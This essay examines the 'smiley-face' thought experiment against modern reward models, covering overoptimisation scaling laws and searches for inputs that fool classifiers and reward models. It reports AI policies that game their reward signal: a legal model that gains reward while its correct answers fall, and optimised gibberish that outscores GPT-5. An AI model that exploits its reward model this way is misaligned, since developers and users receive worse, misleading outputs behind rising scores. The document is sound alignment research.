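# Do learned reward models have "tiny smiley face" optima? What happens when AI systems are optimised hard against them

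## What did the smiley-face case predict?

The smiley-face case is a thought experiment about how a machine that learns its values from examples might go wrong. Engineers train a simple machine to recognise human smiles, then build that recogniser into a far more powerful machine as its measure of success. The powerful machine fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, because the recogniser classifies those as smiles too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), used the case in 2006 against a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

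Neither man had a system to test this on. Developers of language models now use a similar set-up. They train one neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust a language model so that its answers score higher on that network. Researchers can search a reward model for its optima, the inputs it scores highest, and read them to see whether they are any good. They can separately check whether ordinary training ever reaches such inputs, since a reward model may have absurd optima that no training run comes near.

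### Hibbard's proposal

The novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots three laws, the first of which forbade harm to humans. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he disliked the thought of a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, by which he meant the values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others as an animal learns.

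Under the proposal, engineers would first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values. Human happiness would positively reinforce the complex machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would negatively reinforce it. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values.

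Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because the deaths of unhappy people might then reinforce the machine's behaviour. He thought a mother's love for each of her children was a better pattern. Contrary to this advice, reward models give each response a single number.

Five years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in which he quoted the column as an example of technical failure, where code runs as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. In a passage reproduced in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Yudkowsky asked whether a network would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with smiling human faces, and whether a superintelligence hard-wired to such a network would end up tiling the galaxy with these pictures. In the published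 chapter he also described an AI that appears to work during development but becomes catastrophic once it is smarter than its programmers. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), a hostile critique of such scenarios, treats the passage as answering yes to its question, though the sentence Loosemore quotes states only that the AI "may be able to" satisfy its recogniser in this way.

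Nine years later, *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) retold the case in stages. Engineers show the AI examples of happy, smiling people labelled "high value". At first the AI makes real people smile, and everyone takes this as experimental confirmation of the method. Then it becomes clever enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, and the tiling with tiny smiley faces begins. The delay matters more than the smileys because engineers would notice and fix a recogniser that failed on the first day, and this one fails only after a long run of good results.

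### Hibbard's charge of contradiction

Hibbard replied to the draft within days. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, people could also build recognisers of faces, voices and body language more accurate than any human, and that these would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. In his web reply, he argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face, a difference that even a simple network can learn. Loosemore joined the dispute eight years later and found the charge of contradiction reasonable.

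This argument has force against a machine in which one intelligence both judges outcomes and produces them. In Hibbard's 2001 design, relatively simple machines do the recognising first, and a much more complex machine inherits the result. His 2006 defence replaces the simple recogniser with a superhuman one, which is a different proposal, or at least a more demanding reading of the old one. Reward-model training keeps the original division of labour, with one network scoring what another produces. A capable producer can therefore be paired with a fallible scorer without contradiction, and researchers can look for such a pairing.

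The day after Hibbard's email, Yudkowsky (2006) made the related point in *Re: Two draft papers* that an AI is its code, so it does not get to inspect the code and hand it back if it does the wrong thing. He also argued that the recogniser's training would lack a crucial example. A young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so its trainers have no occasion to label one "not a smile". By the time the AI can make them, the trainers' disapproval is outweighed by the vast number of smileys it is producing.

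Loosemore thought that this picture depends on a particular, outdated design, a logical reasoner that treats its own conclusions as infallible. He expected minds that choose actions by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as brains do and neural networks do to some extent, to take context into account and not rely entirely on one explicit statement of the goal. Reward models are an awkward test of that view. They are neural networks, so formal logic can't explain any absurd optima they have. But developers reduce the network's output to one explicit number and then maximise it, which creates the single point of failure that Loosemore wanted to avoid.

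### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky (2006), in a second message headed *Re: Two draft papers*, granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a person. He granted that ordinary networks could tell them apart too, since even two images that differ in a single pixel are different strings of ones and zeros, and a test for equality will separate them. The dispute was about whether the machine would classify both as smiles. That depends on which boundary the machine has learned, because the pictures contain no label that settles it.

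Yudkowsky developed the idea in an essay, *Magical Categories*, which quotes Hibbard's proposal and indignant reply and then tells a parable. Researchers working for the US Army want a network that can spot camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each, and find that it sorts the other half without an error. The Pentagon sends it back because it does no better than chance on new photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that he never traced the story to a source and that it may not be true. He uses it to illustrate that when a system learns from labelled examples, success on test cases from the same source as the training cases doesn't guarantee success on cases from elsewhere.

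In the smiley-face case, the training data contain three smiles, which the trainer marks positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which the trainer marks negative. The machine later has to classify new items: another smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. All the trainer's labels are consistent with a positive category that includes only the new smile from this set, and also with one that includes the molecular smiley faces as well.

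Labelled examples alone do not determine how to classify the images left unlabelled. Suppose each image has three pixels, each black or white. There are 8 possible images and 256 ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels five of the images, eight ways of sorting still fit the labels, and each unlabelled image counts as a smile in exactly four of them. Yudkowsky's own figures are for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them. Any learner that generalises beyond its training examples must therefore favour some ways of sorting over others before it sees the data, a tendency researchers call inductive bias.

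The argument shows that labels alone do not determine how a category extends to new cases, but it does not show that a neural network would extend "smile" to molecular smileys. Yudkowsky states that the outcome depends on how the machine performs induction, and his essay contains no evidence about how any real network does so. He is pessimistic because he thinks "smile", as people want a machine to use the word, is an unnatural category whose boundary depends on the full complexity of human values. A person immediately rejects the molecular smiley based on what they want, and the training examples contain little information about that. Critics have since cited realistic AI-generated faces as a sign that networks learn roughly the same category boundaries as people.

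In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky placed a stronger demand on the learner. Even after a million training cases, he wrote, one cannot assume that the simplest boundary around the positive ones will exclude every molecular smiley that the AI could engineer. Excluding nearly all of them may not be enough, because an optimiser searches for the exceptions. A recogniser that errs on one image in a billion is excellent for sorting holiday photographs but may be useless as an optimiser's target.

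In a later message under the same heading, Hibbard (2006) gave a better answer than the charge of contradiction. He argued that people agree about most classifications, and almost all agree that a molecular smiley is not a human, so a sufficiently intelligent mind reinforced for agreeing with humans will learn to classify as they do. By then he had also given up hard-wiring. In his 2004 design, the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, reinforced by human agreement, while a separate process learns to act on it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine would need an idea of what counts as agreement and might come to prefer tiny molecular loudspeakers that chirp approval.

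Developers train a reward model to agree with human judgements and can retrain it as new judgements come in, which is close to what Hibbard asked for. The evidence on reward models is therefore a fairly direct test of his position.

The two sides also disagreed about what would follow from a perfect recogniser. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that if Hibbard did convey the exact human category "smile", the resulting superintelligence would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This second failure can happen without strange inputs, because the recogniser classifies correctly but smiles are only a sign of what people value. Reward models can fail in the same way, though less obviously, because they learn to predict a rater's approval, and raters sometimes approve of a fluent or flattering answer that is wrong.

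Positions changed only a little afterwards. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, agreed that such a machine could learn them but replied that capability does not imply motivation. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard credited Yudkowsky with being at the forefront of warnings about machines that follow simple instructions to harmful ends. He still thought machines should learn human values statistically, because people cannot write them down as rules, but he now gave part of a chapter to a danger he called corrupting the reward generator. His remedy was to have the machine judge outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at another. If it used the standpoint of people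 before it had altered them, it would gain nothing by altering them so as to please them.

### How a reward model learns

Developers usually start from a language model and replace its final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then collect comparisons in which a rater, usually a person but sometimes another AI system, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers then train the network so that its scores predict the raters' picks.

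The link between scores and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score *r*(A) and response B has score *r*(B), then

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Suppose two answers to "Why is the sky blue?" score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. If the rater preferred the first answer, the loss is 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the rater preferred the second, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the first score down and the second up, almost three times as hard as in the first case.

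The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Training therefore teaches the network only whether a response is better or worse than another response to the same prompt, not whether it is good or bad in itself. Most of the responses being compared come from the language models available at the time, which write fairly sensible text, so raters are usually choosing between two passable answers.

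A response is off-distribution when it is unlike the responses the reward model was trained on. It still gets a score, because the model outputs a number for any text, but that score isn't based on raters' judgements of similar responses. Molecular smileys are off-distribution in this sense for the reason Yudkowsky gave in his first email, which is that people don't label examples nobody has produced yet.

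### Optimising against it

The policy is the language model that developers are optimising, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The starting policy is the policy before training against the reward model begins.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. The process then repeats with a new batch. Over thousands of rounds, the policy can gradually drift towards responses that it would almost never have written at the start. But an update can only reinforce responses that appeared in some batch, so the policy may never find a high-scoring response if there are no moderately high-scoring responses between it and what the policy already writes.

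Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that draws *n* responses from a policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and a larger *n* means harder optimisation. It can select only responses that the policy already produces occasionally. If an absurd, high-scoring response has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, it will appear in about one of every 10,000 batches of 100 responses.

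To compare optimisation methods, or to limit how far one moves the policy, researchers need a measure of that movement. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new policy produces, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new policy's responses, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

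Take a policy that can only answer "yes" or "no". It starts at 50% each, and training moves it to 90% "yes" and 10% "no". The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

A policy that always answered "yes" would have a divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting policy. If the starting policy gave some response once in a million times and the new one gave it every time, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. If the starting policy could never give that response, the divergence would be infinite.

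Many training set-ups discourage this movement with a KL penalty. The algorithm maximises the average reward-model score minus a constant times the KL divergence. With the constant at 0.5, the move from 50% to 90% "yes" incurs a penalty of 0.18 points, so it increases what the algorithm maximises only if it raises the average score by more than that. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the starting policy might plausibly have written, and the reward model has usually had some training on such text. A low rate of absurd output in ordinary training therefore does not show, by itself, that the reward model has no absurd optima.

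### Five claims in place of one

Put in terms of reward models, the smiley-face case bundles together several predictions that could come out differently.

(a) Some inputs score highly even though people would reject them. One clear example is enough to establish this. It is almost certainly true, because every learned classifier makes mistakes somewhere.

(b) Such inputs outscore the best good ones. If a worthless response scores 7 and an excellent one scores 9, an optimiser that can find both will select the excellent one. It will select the worthless one only if that scores higher. To test this prediction, researchers have to compare the highest scores found by a thorough search with the scores of the best answers that people or models can write.

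(c) The inputs are alien, meaning that any reader would see at a glance that they are worthless. A string of gibberish is one example, and the molecular smiley is an extreme one. A mundane exploit, by contrast, overdoes something that people like in moderation, such as length, confidence or agreement with the user.

(d) Real optimisation reaches them. Real optimisation here means the reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling that developers use to improve a model, starting from a policy that writes sensible text. A search that can try any string of characters gives better evidence about (a) to (c) than about (d).

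(e) More optimisation power makes this worse. In Yudkowsky's story, the weak AI behaves well and the strong one does not. In training, this would look like a policy whose answers improve under mild optimisation and get worse under hard optimisation, or a more capable policy that finds exploits a weaker one missed.

On (b), the prediction faces a harder test with reward models than in the original story. In the story, a molecular smiley only has to count as a smile and use so little matter that the AI can make enormously more of them. It doesn't have to be a *better* smile than a human one. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Hibbard's revised design, where the AI ends up mass-producing things it classifies as programmers who look at hydrogen atoms and call them happiness. Hydrogen atoms are what they approve of because hydrogen atoms are easy to make. A reward model scores one response at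 a time, so a policy can't win by writing a trillion mediocre answers, and a bad response has to score higher than a good one. A reward model could rank good responses above bad ones and still be unsafe as the objective of a system that can score higher by producing more.

One of claims (c) and (d) can also be true while the other is false, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them. Overoptimisation curves, which plot real quality as optimisation proceeds, can show quality falling while the score still rises, but not whether the answers have become gibberish or merely long-winded. An unrestricted search might find high-scoring gibberish in every reward model even though every training run ends in flattery. Yudkowsky would then have been right about the shape of learned categories but wrong, so far, about what optimisation produces.

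For (e), it matters a lot whether the recogniser grows along with the optimiser. In Yudkowsky's story, only the optimiser grows. Hibbard expected the recogniser to grow too, and thought that would be enough. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing in his second email that a planet-sized network trained on the same examples would have failed on the tank photographs in the same way. This was a bold claim about systems nobody had built, but researchers can now test a modest version of it by training larger reward models on the same comparisons and optimising equally hard against each.

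### An AI with power over the world

No experiment on reward models tests the part of the story in which the AI gains control over the physical world. Yudkowsky's AI can manufacture objects that its trainers never saw, in quantities that swamp every other signal its recogniser receives, when nobody can correct it any longer. In a reward-model experiment, the policy writes text and researchers read it. If the text is gibberish, they stop the run, add the gibberish to the comparisons with a low rating and retrain the reward model, which is roughly the continual relearning that Hibbard proposed in 2004. Finding that a language model can score well with nonsense is no evidence either way about whether that remedy would work on a machine able to resist it or to manufacture the approval.

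The story also requires a machine that plans how to bring about whatever the recogniser will classify as a smile. In ordinary training, the reward model is used to shape the policy's parameters, but a deployed language model usually runs without it. A policy may have learned to write what scored well without having anything like the aim of scoring well. In 2015 Yudkowsky said that the algorithms of the time were not smart enough to show most of the difficulties he foresaw. Policies have become far more capable since then, so (a) to (e) are more worth testing now, but a test in which the policy only writes answers for a person to read doesn't give it the nanotechnology that the machine has in the story.

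## Does real quality fall when a policy is pushed hard against a reward model?

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They paid people to compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then trained policies against it by reinforcement learning. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, which produced policies at different distances from the same starting policy. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

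Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model's scores predicted. Eventually, policies with higher scores produced summaries that raters liked less.

The paper shows the turning point on a graph without giving it a number, but its other figures give a rough range for it. The final policies had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting policies. Raters preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. On pairs of the 14-nat policy's own summaries, the reward model agreed with raters 62% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with each other (60%). A policy at 250 nats wrote summaries that the researchers called low quality, though the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts. Over a 48-token summary, 250 nats is about 5 nats per token, compared with less than 0.4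 for the policy at 18 nats. The range is rough partly because the final policies trained against a later version of the reward model than the one in the test.

The problem also occurs with metrics that aren't neural networks. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than it did with the reward models.

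### A reward model in place of the raters

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human judgements, because neighbouring policies differ only slightly and each needs its own measurement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the development of InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions.

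The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few had 6 billion.

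The proxy score is the one being optimised, and the gold score is a separate measure that stands in for real quality. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's average is 0 and one point is one standard deviation. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Optimising past that peak is called overoptimisation.

### The two fitted laws

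Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling shows why we might expect a square root. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* draws is roughly √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about ln *n* − 1 when *n* is large, so the winning response's score grows roughly in proportion to *d*.

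They fitted the gold score *R* with *R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-n sampling and *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning. α mainly sets the early gains, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both coefficients depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of training data.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, so the peak is where ln *d* = α/β − 1. The gold score returns to zero where the bracket in the formula is zero, and beyond that point the optimised policy is worse than the starting policy. The paper plots its fitted coefficients but doesn't list them, so the example in this table uses made-up round values.

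| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at *d* = | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Back to zero at *d* = | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 1, β = 0.5 |
| Example peak | 1.00 at 4 nats | 1.36 at 7.4 nats |
| Example return to zero | 16 nats | 55 nats |

In the best-of-n example, real quality peaks at about *n* = 147, and undoing all the gains would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

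Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, which can't be right, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

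The two horizontal axes aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Nathan Lambert estimates about ten times as much in *Lecture 9* of his course on training from human feedback. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting its proxy or gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Stiennon and colleagues had found that human raters judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality when the average reward was the same.

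### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models are harder to overoptimise. With the policy and the comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, while α for reinforcement learning stayed nearly constant, so the formula gives a later and higher peak. In the reinforcement-learning example above, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. One sentence in Gao and colleagues' discussion of policy size can be read to mean that larger reward models peak earlier, but their fitted coefficients imply the opposite, and Lambert says their graphs turn down later and more gently for larger reward models.

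This gives some support to Hibbard's expectation that better recognisers would be harder to fool. But the improvement was gradual over a thousandfold range of sizes. The largest proxy was also only half the size of the model whose judgements it was learning, whereas Hibbard had in mind a recogniser more accurate than any human.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons lowered the loss more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

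Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with newer models. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They applied best-of-n sampling with *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, these peaks grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992). The plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

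Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. A comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, and a response outside the data is average as far as anyone can tell. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

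σ √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this ceiling, so ten times as many comparisons justify moving only about 2.3 nats further. The formula explains why the gains stop, but it doesn't by itself predict a fall, because in this theory, a policy that strays outside the data finds average responses, not bad ones. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

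### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. There is then no scoring network with absurd optima for the policy to find, so one might hope that quality would no longer fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that quality also rises and then falls under direct alignment algorithms. Its gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a policy's responses. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as that formula. The evidence for the particular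 formula is therefore weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall. Correcting for response length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

This result is evidence against the decline being caused by a peculiarity of scalar reward models. A policy that learns directly from a limited set of comparisons also has to generalise to new responses, and it can do so incorrectly.

### Lucky errors and meaningless scores

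A high proxy score can mislead in two ways, which Gao and colleagues relate to two varieties of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional variety, the response is an ordinary one that the reward model happened to overrate. In the extremal variety, the response is off-distribution, where the score has little to do with quality.

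Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then the expected quality of a response is

proxy score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score, so the selected response's quality is, on average, lower than its score. But its expected quality still rises whenever its score does. Errors like this can therefore explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it falls.

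Rarer and larger errors can make quality fall. For example, a reward model might measure quality perfectly except that it mistakenly gives ten extra points to one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. A sample of 100 responses rarely includes one of these mistakes, so best-of-100 winners average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. A sample of 3,000 includes about three, and the winner is usually the best of those, so average quality is only 0.9. With 10,000 responses there are about ten mistakes to choose from, and the average rises to 1.5. Average quality never drops below the starting policy's, because the mistakes are as likely to affect good responses as bad ones.

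Real quality can fall below the starting policy's only if the reward model's errors favour bad responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers are better, which keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. They expect such errors to be the main cause of the downward bend, and so of β. This is an interpretation, since they did not measure the effect of these errors separately from that of lucky errors, but the poor summaries at 250 nats fit it better than they fit lucky errors.

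A reward model can favour bad responses even when their text looks ordinary. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) models a proxy that misjudges responses only within certain ranges of true quality. If the proxy is inaccurate among the highest-scoring responses, results may look acceptable at small KL divergences and then collapse as the divergence grows. If it ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the other 90%, results come close to the best possible at moderate divergences. A reward model can therefore do well when tested on typical pairs of responses and still fail on the few responses that hard optimisation selects.

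An imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee that real quality will rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of when best-of-n and similar methods lead to steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. For example, an error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm.

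### What a falling average leaves open

When the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the policy must be producing some responses that the reward model overrates. To the extent that the gold score reflects human judgment, this supports claim (a), that some inputs score highly even though people would reject them. It also supports part of claim (b), because the worse responses outscore better ones found with lighter optimisation. It doesn't show that the worse responses would outscore the best answer a person could write.

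The curve can't show whether the bad responses are alien, which is claim (c), because each point is an average. A drop of 0.5 could mean that every response got slightly worse, or that nine in ten stayed the same while the tenth turned into gibberish and lost 5 points.

Gao and colleagues show best-of-*n* winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At *n* = 10 the winner is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From *n* = 100 to *n* = 1,000 the winner is a fluent but useless sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. One riddle is weak evidence about what bad responses are like in general, because individual prompts don't follow the average curve closely and best-of-*n* can only pick from responses the starting policy already produces.

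### When the gold standard is itself a model

At *n* = 30,000 the winner is a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model gives it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge answer, even though the pothole answer is worse.

The method's most serious weakness is that the two models can share errors. Gao and colleagues' proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and were trained on its labels. If both models overrate a worthless response, the gold score rises as the policy learns to produce it. The gold-score curves may therefore understate the decline in quality and place the peak too late. The gold model can also go wrong on text unlike its training data, so a low gold score doesn't prove that a response is bad. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be correlated, and that their set-up can't capture the gap between the labels and what people want.

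Lambert describes a variant from the AI company Anthropic that stays closer to human judgement. Its researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. This exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but not mistakes that raters made throughout. Two networks trained alike on similar data may well also misjudge strange text in the same way, which the test would miss.

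Researchers have recently found ways to measure the curve without a gold model. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict, before any optimisation, how much people will gain from optimising a given proxy. The method covers only small KL divergences, so it provides little evidence about the far end of the curve, where the smiley-face prediction applies.

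When questions have known answers, researchers can measure quality by counting how many the model gets right. *Better Call Reward* (2026) does this for a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while the number of correct answers on 84 test questions fell from 42 to 28. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only 4 right that it had got wrong. Errors that fell equally on right and wrong answers can't explain this net loss of 137. The model's answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

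## What scores highest when the search is unrestricted?

Overoptimisation experiments start from a policy that writes sensible text. To find a reward model's optima, researchers need a search that can consider any string, including those that no language model would normally write. Researchers first ran such searches on image classifiers.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories would label with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which stores the best image so far for each category, randomly alters one of them, and keeps the altered version in any category where it scores higher than the stored one.

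In one version the algorithm altered individual pixels, and the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the network's median confidence in these images was only 22%, though for 45 categories the search found an image that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. In another version the algorithm built images out of smooth, symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds the median confidence was 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

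A person would not have guessed the labels of the patterned images, but could often see the connection once told. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. These images are closer to Yudkowsky's molecular smiley than the static is, because a smiley also keeps a few distinguishing features of a smile and leaves out the rest of the face.

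The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website had already used the same pattern-building method to breed such pictures, selecting them by eye, and the network often labelled those pictures sensibly. When the researchers selected pictures by the network's scores instead, the results became unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier has to learn only what separates one category from the others. The images it classifies as "baseball" can then far outnumber those that look like baseballs.

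Many of the images also fooled networks that had played no part in the search. When two networks differed only in their random starting values, the second gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved against the first. Both were at least 99% confident in only 6% of them. Networks with different designs agreed on about a fifth of the images. Some of the errors therefore come from the training data or the general method, and others are specific to one network.

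Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training data as a separate category. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because the search found new fooling images each time. For the photograph network, one round cut median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website into the new category, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the pattern-building method.

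Fooling images are good evidence for claim (a), that some inputs score highly though people would reject them, and for claim (c), that such inputs can be alien. They provide little evidence about claim (b), that bad inputs outscore the best good ones, because a classifier's confidence, unlike a reward model's score, can't exceed 100%, and real photographs already get close to that.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

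In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable search on reward models. Their main target was a model that the developer Skywork built on Meta's language model Llama. It had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from this reward model, with no KL penalty. Before the language model's output was scored, a fixed scramble replaced each token (a word or fragment of a word) with a different one, turning sensible writing into gibberish. Using only the resulting score, training gradually changed the language model's output so that the scrambled version scored higher. The search therefore started from text that ordinary training would hardly ever produce.

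In a second variant, the researchers used a language model that numbers its tokens differently from the reward model, and converted its token numbers into text using the reward model's vocabulary. They also repeated both variants on another Skywork reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. In each case, they tested eight responses to each of 100 prompts and compared every response with the answer OpenAI's GPT-5 gave to the same prompt.

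| Responses | Llama-based: average score | Llama-based: share beating GPT-5 | Qwen-based: average score | Qwen-based: share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised gibberish, scrambled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |
| Optimised gibberish, mismatched vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |

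The Llama-based reward model scored all 800 responses from the scrambled variant higher than GPT-5's answers. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimised response mixed programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" with scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

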